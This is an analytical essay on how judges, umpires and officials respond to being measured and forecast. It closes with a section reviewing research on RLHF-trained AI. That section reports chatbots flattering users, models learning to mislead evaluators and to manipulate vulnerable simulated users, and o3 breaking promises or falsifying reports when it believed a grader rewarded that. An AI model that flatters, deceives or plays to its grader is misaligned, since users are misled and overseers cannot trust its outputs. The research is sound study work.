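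An early version of a study of baseball umpires, reported by the University of Texas at Austin (2007), covered every pitch in the 2004 to 2006 seasons. It found that umpires favoured pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, but less so in parks with cameras, at well-attended games and when the next call could end the batter's turn. *Strike Three*, the published article (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011), similarly found that the bias appeared mainly when umpires faced little scrutiny.

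Umpires travel between ballparks, so the same people apparently made fairer calls in games where cameras checked them but did not carry the improvement over to other games. The basketball referees' improvement, if real, lasted for years without a new monitoring system. A court that measured only some of its judges' work would need to know which pattern to expect.

Pitchers adapted to the umpires as well. When they expected bias against them, they threw more pitches straight over home plate, where the umpire had less room for judgement. Such pitches are easier to hit, so the bias could harm a pitcher's results even if the umpire made no wrong calls. Similarly, defendants who expect a judge to be harsh might accept plea bargains to avoid a trial, and the judge's trial record would then leave out the people most afraid of that judge.

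The main weakness of the baseball study is that the bias itself is disputed, and the cameras could not have removed a bias that did not exist. Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, re-examined the early version of the study and was not convinced. According to Baseball Prospectus, two later papers investigated the question with millions of pitches, one covering 1997 to 2008 and the other 1989 to 2010. *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires* discusses how the results can change with the choice of data, period, statistical model and racial categories.

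### What separates improvement from playing to the measure

Measurement seems safest when the number measures the goal itself, or something very close to it. An umpire's job is to call strikes correctly, so an umpire who tries to agree with an accurate camera is trying to do the job. Speed is only part of a judge's job, and the American and Croatian judges could improve their numbers while doing the rest of the job worse.

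| Officials | How they were exposed | What the number left out | Signs of improvement or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| American federal judges | Named on a public list | Quality of rulings | Faster decisions, but appeal courts upheld fewer |
| Croatian judges | Quotas tied to discipline and promotion | Most of the quality of rulings | Month-end rush and slightly more appeals |
| Chilean court managers | Private dashboard | Quality of rulings | Higher clearance rates, no harm detected |
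| Washington trial judges | Elections and news coverage | Cases the public did not notice | Longer sentences near elections |
| Basketball referees | Publicity about the group | Whether each call was right | Bias apparently disappeared |
| Baseball umpires | Cameras run for the league | Little about ball and strike calls | Less bias in parks with cameras, but disputed |

It also matters whether anyone can check each decision. A camera can check every pitch, while an appeal court reviews only the rulings that somebody challenges. A judge under pressure can therefore save time on cases that are unlikely to be appealed, such as those of people who cannot afford to appeal. Neither the federal study nor the Croatian one could detect mistakes in cases that nobody appealed, so both may understate the harm.

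A test for bias needs less information. Chen could treat the effect of football results on asylum rulings as a bias without knowing which claims deserved to succeed. A judge can reduce this effect only by changing the rulings, and removing it seems unlikely to make them worse unless the judge just adds an opposite bias to cancel it out.

Such a test works much better for a group than for one judge. Suppose a judge who grants 35 per cent of claims has decided 1,000 of them, half after a football win and half after a loss. The difference between the two grant rates would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is larger than the 3.7-point effect Chen found, so a published score for each judge would mostly reflect luck. Referees apparently responded to a finding about the whole group, so a court might benefit without scoring individual judges.

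The effect of higher stakes depends on the measure. In the model of effort, a larger b does no harm when k is 0, but takes more away from fairness as k rises. A league could probably get more accurate calls by dismissing umpires who disagree with an accurate camera. A court that dismissed judges for missing a quota would close more cases and perhaps produce more bad rulings. Low stakes don't fully prevent harm either, since federal judges rushed their decisions just to avoid embarrassment.

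A judge's grant rate is a poor measure by these standards. There is no correct rate to aim at, the database cannot show which claims were valid, and publishing the rate can put the judge's career at risk. A judge with an unusually low rate could respond by reading files more carefully or by granting a few doubtful claims until the rate looked normal, and the published rate would rise either way.

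A forecast of a ruling is an even worse target, because following it to look consistent or defying it to look independent does not improve the decision.

### How an experiment could test forecasts

None of these studies tested how officials respond to a forecast of their own decision in a particular case. The Kenyan reports came closest, because they included a rough forecast of clearance rates. The other studies concern records, publicity, deadlines or elections, and officials may respond differently to a forecast. A judge can prove a forecast wrong with one decision, while one more grant changes the judge's grant rate over 100 cases by only one percentage point.

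A good place for an experiment would be a court with many similar cases, each assigned at random to a judge who sits alone. Software would forecast every ruling before the hearing. Researchers would randomly assign each judge to see either some forecasts or none. Each judge in the first group would see the forecasts for a random half of their cases, and the rest would stay sealed.

Besides comparing each judge's open and sealed cases, the researchers could compare the sealed cases with cases decided by judges who never saw any forecasts. That would show whether reading forecasts in some cases changed how judges decided others, the same question that arises with the travelling umpires. They could also tell half of the judges who saw forecasts that the court president would see the forecasts too. This would separate the effect of information from the effect of pressure, which was not possible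 in the basketball and Kenyan studies.

To measure the reaction function, researchers would need forecasts that vary for reasons unrelated to the case. Showing judges false numbers would achieve this but would be indefensible in real cases. Researchers could instead use two models with similar accuracy and choose at random which model's forecast to show. Suppose the first model gives one group of files a 40 per cent chance of a grant and the second gives the same files 60 per cent. If judges grant 45 per cent of the claims when they see the lower forecast and 55 per cent when they see the higher one, the reaction function has a steepness of 0.5.

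The experiment would also need to test whether the rulings got better. A panel of experienced judges who had not seen the forecasts could decide a random sample of the same files. If open forecasts brought rulings closer to the panel's decisions, that would be evidence of improvement, whereas rulings that moved closer only to the forecasts would show that the judges were just conforming. Because a panel can share the trial judges' prejudices, the researchers should also check whether irrelevant facts, such as the outcome of the previous case, had less influence on the rulings.

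These tests need very different amounts of data. In a court that grants 35 per cent of claims, about 1,400 cases with open forecasts and 1,400 with sealed ones would usually be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in the grant rate. If the previous case shifts the grant rate by two percentage points, detecting the removal of that effect would require more than 35,000 cases in each group. Only a very large court system could run that test, and it would take years.

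Even an honest forecast could cause someone to lose an asylum claim they would otherwise have won, so a court might begin with less serious decisions, such as whether to postpone a hearing. It could also ask judges to decide closed cases as an exercise. That would be safer but less informative, because judges would have no reason to fear a superior, a newspaper or an election.

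## What litigants and governments do with judges' records

Litigants and governments can use a judge's record even if the judge never reacts to it. A plaintiff can file where a favourable judge sits, and a government can dismiss a judge whose rulings it dislikes. Either way, a different judge decides the case, which may change the outcome.

### How patent owners chose Judge Albright

Many of the 94 federal trial districts in the United States have several divisions, each with its own courthouse. Most courts assign new cases at random, but usually only among the judges of the division where the plaintiff filed. If a division has one judge, the plaintiff knows who will hear the case. Vladeck's *The Growing Abuse of Single-Judge Divisions* found that a single judge heard every new civil case in eight of Texas's 27 divisions.

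Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, joined the federal court for the Western District of Texas in 2018. He lived in Austin but set up his chambers 100 miles away in Waco, where he was the only judge. A patent owner can sue a company in any district where the company has an established place of business. The Western District includes Austin, so a technology company with an office there could be sued in Waco. *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) reports that the district received 17 patent cases a quarter in the year before Albright arrived and about 140 a quarter over the next three years. In 2021, patent owners filed one in four American patent cases in Waco.

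Albright scheduled trials for about 18 months after a case began. A company accused of infringement can ask the Patent Office's appeal board to cancel the patent, but that also takes about 18 months, and the board has often declined to hear the challenge when a trial would come first. Lawyers also believed that Albright rarely rejected patents for covering something unpatentable, such as an abstract idea, and rarely transferred cases to other courts.

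Ganglmair and colleagues model what such a judge is worth to a plaintiff. In a scaled version of their illustrative example, a patent owner spends $250,000 on a case with an even chance of winning $1 million. If the owner loses, the court may also declare the patent invalid, which would cost the owner $2 million in future licence fees. If the chance of invalidation after a loss is one in eight with Albright and one in four with any other judge, suing is worth $125,000 on average with Albright and nothing with anyone else.

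### What random assignment changed

In July 2022 the chief judge ordered that Waco patent cases be assigned at random among the district's twelve judges. In the example, a one-in-ten chance of getting Albright makes the lawsuit worth only $12,500. If losing the patent would cost $2.2 million instead of $2 million, the lawsuit would lose money on average, but it would still be worth filing if Albright were certain to hear it.

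Ganglmair and colleagues compared filings in the district with those in other federal courts before and after the order. Albright's share of new patent cases fell from 100 to 11 per cent, and the number of new cases fell from 76 a month to 22. Most of the patent owners who had been suing in the district stopped filing new cases there. The random draw also let the researchers compare Albright with other judges on similar cases. He did schedule trials sooner, and his cases were less likely to involve the question of whether the patent covered something patentable.

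Other counts suggest a smaller effect. The law firm Goodwin (2023) found that Albright still received nearly half of Waco's patent cases in the first seven months. Ganglmair and colleagues left out related cases, which probably explains much of the difference, because a case that shares a patent with a pending one can go to the same judge. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize* (2023) reported only a modest fall in the district's patent filings in the second half of 2022. Two of the three researchers on the Ganglmair study had funding from a trade association of technology companies, which patent owners often sue.

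Random assignment in one district did not stop plaintiffs from choosing between districts. By April 2026 they had moved to another Texas federal court and were filing large numbers of patent cases there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026).

Sharing cases among many judges still makes the choice of court less valuable. Suppose the rate at which judges rule for patent owners has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A plaintiff who can choose among single-judge divisions will easily find a judge 15 points above the average. If the same judges sat in randomly formed courts of twelve, the courts' averages would have a standard deviation of only about four points. Real courts probably differ by more than that, because judges in one place share local rules and habits.

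### Whether plaintiffs needed software

Albright gave interviews and speeches about wanting patent cases, and the local newspaper reported in 2019 that he had made this known "in no uncertain terms", so patent owners did not need software to find him. The first plaintiffs could not have analysed his record because he was a new judge and did not have one yet.

Matthew Kacsmaryk became the only judge in the Amarillo division of the Northern District of Texas in 2019. Lawyers for conservative causes knew his views and brought him cases of national importance. He suspended the approval of the abortion drug mifepristone and blocked changes to immigration policy across the country. Mead's *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* points out that the State of Texas also picks judges this way when it sues federal agencies.

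Software is more useful for learning about judges who have no reputation, or for answering a narrow question such as how often a judge dismisses securities cases. Pre/Dicta's venue comparisons are meant for these uses, but apparently nobody has measured how often such comparisons change where plaintiffs file. France's Constitutional Council feared that profiling might lead litigants to choose courts strategically, but litigants in Texas did this with information from newspapers and conferences, which a ban on statistics would not have restricted.

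In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, recommended that courts assign suits against government policies at random across a whole district. The policy was advisory, and federal law leaves assignment to each court. The Northern District of Texas declined to adopt it. Its chief judge, David Godbey, wrote that the consensus among the district's judges was "not to make any change", according to Daily Journal.

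Senator Mitch McConnell (2025) defends single-judge divisions, arguing that Democrats attack them because they dislike the decisions coming out of Texas, and that an unelected body is trying to do what Congress has not done. Many critics probably do dislike the decisions, but random assignment would also stop liberal plaintiffs from picking a sympathetic judge elsewhere. The American Bar Association (ABA, 2023) supports random assignment because it avoids the appearance that litigants can choose their judge. Mead responds to the argument for local courts that sparing people a long journey matters little when a state government challenges a national policy.

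### The dismissal of immigration judges

The American government can remove immigration judges much more easily than Albright or Kacsmaryk, who have life tenure. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and the attorney general appoints them. Lawyers from another executive department, Homeland Security, argue for deportation in front of them. Until recently, the Justice Department could dismiss a permanent immigration judge only for a reason connected with the quality of the service, a protection many other federal employees also have.

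In *Key Trump Deportation Strategies*, Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations' special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, says the Trump administration dismissed at least 130 of these judges between January 2025 and June 2026, including 13 supervisors and nine appeal judges. At least 721 immigration judges were serving the day before President Trump returned to office. Many others resigned. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 judges who were dismissed or resigned in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years.

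Earlier presidents also tried to shape this bench. *An Empirical Study of Political Control over Immigration Adjudication* (Kim and Semet, 2020) found that every administration since 2001 had favoured particular professional backgrounds when appointing judges. The Biden administration dismissed at least six of Trump's appointees in 2022, but no earlier administration had dismissed judges on the scale of 2025.

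Immigration judges' legal protection against dismissal is now in doubt. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, ruled that the attorney general can remove immigration judges at will. The board later applied the ruling to eleven more judges. *Keeping Our Eyes On the Prize* (Ricketts, 2026) reports that a full federal appeals court will hear the first two judges' challenge on 10 December 2026. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that another dismissed judge's lawsuit can proceed.

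### Whether asylum records decided who was dismissed

The dismissal letters gave no individual reasons, so the evidence that judges' records mattered comes from comparing dismissed judges with those who were kept. Nehamas, McCann and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the New York Times, using court data up to February 2026. Satterthwaite compared only judges hired in April and July 2023, many of whom lost their jobs just before their probation ended.

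| | Dismissed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum grant rate in Trump's second term | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 recruits with grant rates above the national average, their court's average or both | 18 of 24 | At most 5 of 20 |
| 2023 recruits who had represented or helped immigrants | 16 of 26 | 7 of 20 |

The gap between 46 and 15 per cent exaggerates the difference between the two groups. The dismissed judges decided their cases earlier in the term, when grant rates were higher everywhere, and many sat in cities where most judges grant asylum often. *How firing 57% of the bench remade SF's immigration court* (Cottrell, 2025) reports that 11 of 12 dismissed judges in San Francisco had granted asylum or other relief in more than 90 per cent of cases. The government may have dismissed them only to shrink that court, which it later closed.

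Satterthwaite's comparison avoids much of this problem, because the 2023 recruits had been in office for about the same time and she also compared them with their own courts. A difference of 18 of 24 versus 5 of 20 would rarely arise by chance. But the dismissed recruits were more likely to have worked for immigrants, so the government may have dismissed them for their background rather than their rulings. These explanations are hard to separate, since former immigration lawyers may grant asylum more often. Most of the seven judges who kept their jobs despite such a background had high denial rates or had also worked as prosecutors or for Homeland Security, which suggests that background alone did not determine who was dismissed.

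Two federal employees told the New York Times that White House and Justice Department officials were examining how often judges granted asylum. Christopher Day, a military lawyer who served as a temporary judge, granted asylum far more often than any other temporary judge and lost the post within two months. However, a judge's record cannot explain every dismissal. Ricketts writes that the two judges in the appeal due on 10 December lost their jobs because officials mistook them for probationary employees.

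The government denies that it tells judges how to rule. A Justice Department spokesman, Chad Gilmartin, described the changes as "re-evaluations of personnel and processes" but did not explain how the department chose whom to dismiss. In February 2025 the acting head of the immigration courts' agency issued a memo accusing the Biden administration of favouritism in hiring. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EOIR Acting Director issues PM 25-24 to reset adjudicator personnel hiring* summarises the memo as a justification of the firings.

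The agency made its clearest statement about statistics six months after the first dismissals. Owen (2025), in *Adjudicator Independence and Impartiality*, told judges that it is inappropriate to assess their performance simply by the outcomes of their cases. But the memo added that "statistically improbable outcome metrics" might indicate bias and justify action, after allowing for the number and type of cases. On its own, this policy is close to what Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended. If the agency had applied it evenly, it would also have investigated judges with unusually low grant rates. Of the 78 dismissed judges with public asylum data, only 17 per cent had grant rates at or below both averages. Stephen Legomsky feared that officials would simply fire the outliers, and this seems to have happened mainly to judges with high grant rates.

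Some judges were dismissed even after they became stricter. The government dismissed Jem Sponzo and Kyle Dandelet in New York in May 2026, although both had denied more claims since the election, according to *Trump Administration Fires Two More New York City Immigration Judges* (Taft, 2026). Their earlier decisions were still on their records. A new judge who hears about this has a reason to be strict from the first case.

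### Why the remaining judges grant asylum less often

Judges granted asylum in 5.5 per cent of decisions in June 2026, compared with 32 per cent at the end of President Biden's term. Replacing judges explains only part of this fall. By April 2026 the administration had dismissed about 100 of the 750 judges it started with. If every judge had an equal caseload, grant rates of 46 per cent for the dismissed judges and 15 per cent for the rest would average about 19 per cent, so removing the dismissed judges would lower the average by roughly 4 percentage points.

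In the 2026 fiscal year, only 43 per cent of the judges deciding asylum cases had been in office before Trump's return. The New York Times found that new appointees granted 6 per cent of claims. If the longer-serving judges granted 15 per cent, the average would be about 10 per cent. Replacing judges would then account for roughly nine points of the fall from 32 to 10 per cent, and changes in how the existing judges decided would account for the other 13. This estimate probably overstates the effect of turnover, because the dismissed judges would also have granted fewer claims had they stayed.

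TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by 33 percentage points on average. The rise cannot all be a reaction to the dismissals, because national grant rates had already fallen from over 50 per cent to 32 per cent under Biden.

Some of the later fall in the grant rate may come from a change in the cases. Many recent applicants are fleeing poverty or violence that does not meet the legal definition of persecution. Nehamas and colleagues adjusted for applicants' nationality, date of arrival and detention, and still found a broad decline, but their data could not show whether individual claims had become weaker in other ways. Detention also affects which claims reach a decision, because more detained applicants now give up. This can lower or raise the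 grant rate, depending on whether the applicants who give up have strong or weak claims.

The law changed as well. Immigration judges must follow the rulings of an appeals board. NPR's *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy* (2026) reports that the administration cut this board from 28 members to 15, starting with Biden's most recent appointees. The agency that runs the courts also encouraged judges to reject incomplete applications without a full hearing. Even a judge who didn't fear dismissal would have to follow a new precedent, and would grant fewer claims as a result.

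There is good evidence that judges felt pressure too. More than two dozen who had served under the second Trump administration described it to the New York Times, including Holly D'Andrea, the president of the judges' union, who was still in office. One serving judge said judges had to tell a supervisor whenever they released someone on bond. Day told Congress that, during new judges' training, the agency's director had mentioned almost 100 dismissals and told them officials were watching them closely. Brea Burgie, who was dismissed in Colorado, told NOTUS that most of her colleagues would do what was needed to keep their jobs.

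These accounts make it likely that fear reduced the number of grants, but they don't show by how much. Researchers could estimate this by comparing the decisions of the remaining judges in a court before and after the government dismissed one of their colleagues. A dismissal should affect judges in the same building most, whereas a new precedent applies in every court at once. If grant rates for applicants of the same nationality fell further in those courts after a dismissal than they did elsewhere, pressure would be the likely reason. The estimate would be too low if judges in other courts had also heard about the dismissals.

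New judges' low grant rates also have several possible explanations. The government advertised for "deportation judges", so it may have attracted people who were already inclined to refuse claims. Two-thirds of the new judges list no experience of immigration law in their official biographies, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). New judges also have the least protection against dismissal.

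### Whether to limit the power or the information

The Waco order is the best evidence that the power to choose a judge matters more than information about the judge. Albright's record was as public after July 2022 as before, but most of the new cases stopped coming once plaintiffs could no longer be sure of getting him. Albright also had life tenure, so he stayed in office until he chose to leave, even though senators complained about the concentration of cases and the Chief Justice ordered a review. The court reduced his share of patent cases without anyone threatening his job. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright's Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026) reported his plan to step down at the end of August 2026.

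Records still matter because governments can use them to choose which judges to dismiss. Once judges notice that colleagues who grant many claims are losing their jobs, they see each grant as a risk to their own. If a government dismissed judges by lottery, the others would have nothing to gain by refusing more claims.

A French-style ban on analysing published rulings would not have kept immigration judges' records from the Justice Department, which runs the immigration courts and has all the records. But it could have stopped TRAC, journalists and Satterthwaite from showing which judges the government dismissed. Secrecy is more useful against people who depend on public data, such as strangers who want to shame a judge. Townhall, a conservative website, reproduced a post that singled out one judge for approving 97 per cent of asylum claims. She had already been dismissed, and there is no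 evidence that the figure led to threats.

Tenure protects bad judges as well as good ones from their employer, and an elected government can reasonably want to correct gaps between judges as wide as those in the earlier asylum studies. A rule that allows dismissal only for good cause would let the government dismiss a judge after reading the judge's files and finding that the judge had ignored the law, but not because of a grant rate alone. The rule would not help military lawyers on six-month terms, or stop a supervisor from asking a judge to explain every release on bond. Satterthwaite wants Congress to create independent immigration courts, which would also mean that the Justice Department no longer manages the judges.

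Random assignment stops litigants from choosing their judge and court presidents from giving a sensitive case to a judge they can rely on. Immigration courts already assigned most cases without regard to their merits, but this did nothing to protect the judges who heard them. Random assignment also cannot stop parties from settling or changing their arguments once they learn who their judge is.

A judge might read a forecast of their own ruling and follow it without any outside pressure. Of the three remedies, tenure, random assignment and secrecy, only secrecy would help here, and the forecast would have to be kept from the judge.

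## Whether AI systems trained on approval steer the people who approve

Lawyers who want a forecast of a judge have to buy or build one, whereas a chatbot's developers build a forecast of its overseers into its training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers use those comparisons to train software to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the software predicts people will approve of. The chatbot can get a higher rating by giving a better answer or one that people wrongly think is better.

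Katyal did something similar when he shaped his argument around a forecast of Chief Justice Roberts, but Roberts also heard from the government's lawyers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to quit their job usually hears no opposing side. A chatbot in training is also rewarded for approval itself, which is a more direct incentive than the one described earlier, where a forecaster rewarded for accuracy could gain by making a judge more predictable.

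### How a reward model forecasts its raters

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how this training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, y and y′, and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the most widely used version, the scores forecast the rater's choice:

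probability of preferring y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Raters are equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores. If the scores differ by 0.41, raters are expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer 60 per cent of the time. The scores therefore predict how overseers will choose, although usually for a pool of raters and not one named person.

Developers then adjust the chatbot to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If this worked perfectly, each answer's probability after training would be proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores.

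Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the original chatbot agrees with it 30 per cent of the time. Assume for simplicity that every answer that agrees gets one score and every correction gets another. The table shows how often the chatbot would agree after training.

| How often raters prefer agreement to correction | Agreement before training | After light training (β = 1) | After heavy training (β = 5) |
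|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 39% | 76% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 30% | 22% | 5% |

Heavy training on approval turns a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot, which can be a good thing. If raters mildly prefer corrections, for example, the chatbot almost stops agreeing with mistakes. Training has little effect where the original chatbot almost never agrees with a mistake, because it only changes how often the chatbot gives answers that it might already give.

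Raters can also prefer agreement in most comparisons without making the chatbot more sycophantic. Suppose they prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine-tenths of the comparisons, but in the remaining tenth agreement is so foolish that they reject it 99 times in 100. The strong rejections in that tenth outweigh the slight preference elsewhere, so agreement scores slightly lower on average than correction, and light training makes the chatbot agree less.

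Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a user's mistake. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

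Raters may reward agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. They did not test this, but if they are right, it is a reason to worry about the thumbs-up button in a chat app, where the rater is always the person who asked.

### What would count as steering

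An AI system trained on approval may predict its overseers' judgements, act on those predictions, and change the overseers' standards as a result. These three claims are easy to confuse. Researchers can test whether the system predicts judgements by comparing its forecasts with verdicts that were not used to build them. To test whether it acts on a forecast, they have to change what it predicts overseers will reward, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. Flattery alone is not enough evidence, because a chatbot may simply have picked up a habit of agreeing during training. The forecast may have stayed in the reward model, which the chatbot doesn't need once training is over.

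If people's standards changed, they would later judge other work differently. A rater who approves one persuasive but wrong answer may be just as strict with the next.

Training a chatbot against a fixed reward model doesn't reward it for changing anyone's standards, because people gave their ratings before the training began, just as judges made their rulings before a model was trained on them. But if developers keep collecting ratings from people who use the chatbot, any change in those people's standards affects the next reward model.

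### Early experiments with raters and users

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models for approval makes their errors harder to spot. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program.

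| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely rose. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

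The programming task also shows that a simple rule can predict an overseer's verdicts. A pilot study found that evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators.

The question-answering results now look much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found that the experiment's code cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages at all. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise one, training can only teach the model to sound right.

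Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, but they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They say Wen's team regarded the limited information as part of the design.

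Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, where developers try to give the model and the rater what they need. The experiment is more informative about tasks too hard for the overseer to check. Even the original evaluators had three minutes for a passage that would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained directly on correctness misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, not training itself.

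Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had also co-led an experiment on user feedback, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Some of these users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave better ratings when they got it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

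When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and still gave everyone else sensible advice. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find about two bad ones. Adding safety examples to the training, or using other AI models to filter out bad conversations, sometimes helped and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

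In one version of the experiment, simulated users were undecided about a harmful act, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to make that choice more likely by leaving out the drawbacks. In this version, the reward depended on changing the users, because they gave their ratings after the change. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and we can't learn from simulated users how many real people would respond this way. But the experiment does show that a chatbot can learn to treat people differently according to how they are likely to rate it.

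### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and started replacing it with an earlier version four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

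OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not say how much each change contributed.

The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between versions and how much they used it. These users liked it, but if flattery raises ratings, a test based on ratings will favour the more flattering version. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It later called this the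 wrong decision, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

The episode is good evidence that training on approval can make a widely used system more flattering. It is weaker evidence about what the model predicted, since training could have produced the flattery as a simple habit. OpenAI also did not report whether a few days of flattery changed how users judged later answers.

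Ratings from real use also suggest this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to chatbot conversations that could disempower them, for example by weakening their judgment. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response. People may also rate conversations about personal troubles more highly for other reasons.

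### Whether a system acts on what it expects its grader to reward

A system that aims at approval and a system that aims to do the job well behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on invented documents (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). In one set, the grader, an automated program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. If each copy does what its documents say the grader rewards, the grader's supposed preference is influencing the copies more than the leaders' is.

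The researchers used early and late versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its programming task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
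|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late version had broken its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task. Most of the difference therefore came from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty, which made the model more honest. This is encouraging as long as the grader does reward honesty, but it also means that a model could do well on a test of honesty because it expects honesty to score well there, and behave differently where it expects something else to score well.

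The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports, and in one where the documents concerned trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders. When the documents described conflicts between users' and leaders' preferences and didn't mention the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to anything they read.

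Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another research group had trained to cheat on programming tasks. One, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, followed the grader's supposed style much more than the original model did. The average difference between copies with opposite documents was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The documents had not mentioned cheating, so learning to exploit one kind of test seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

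This is the strongest evidence that a system acts on a prediction of its overseer. But the versions of o3 had no safety training and came from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways.

The grader was also a program, and flattery from a model doesn't change a program's standards. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on simple habits to please users in ordinary chat but still reason about graders when it is programming. Their results do not show that chatbots work out what human raters want.

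### Whether flattery changes people's later judgments

Flattery can change what people think about the matter they are discussing. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI system. Those randomly assigned to a flattering version came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

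They nevertheless trusted the flattering system more, were more willing to use it again and rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. Two more experiments, with 1,605 people and invented dilemmas, found similar effects on judgment. An online community had judged the person in those dilemmas to be in the wrong, so the flattery seems to have made people's judgment worse while it raised their approval. In one of the two experiments, telling some participants that the answer came from a person made no significant difference to how far flattery changed their judgment.

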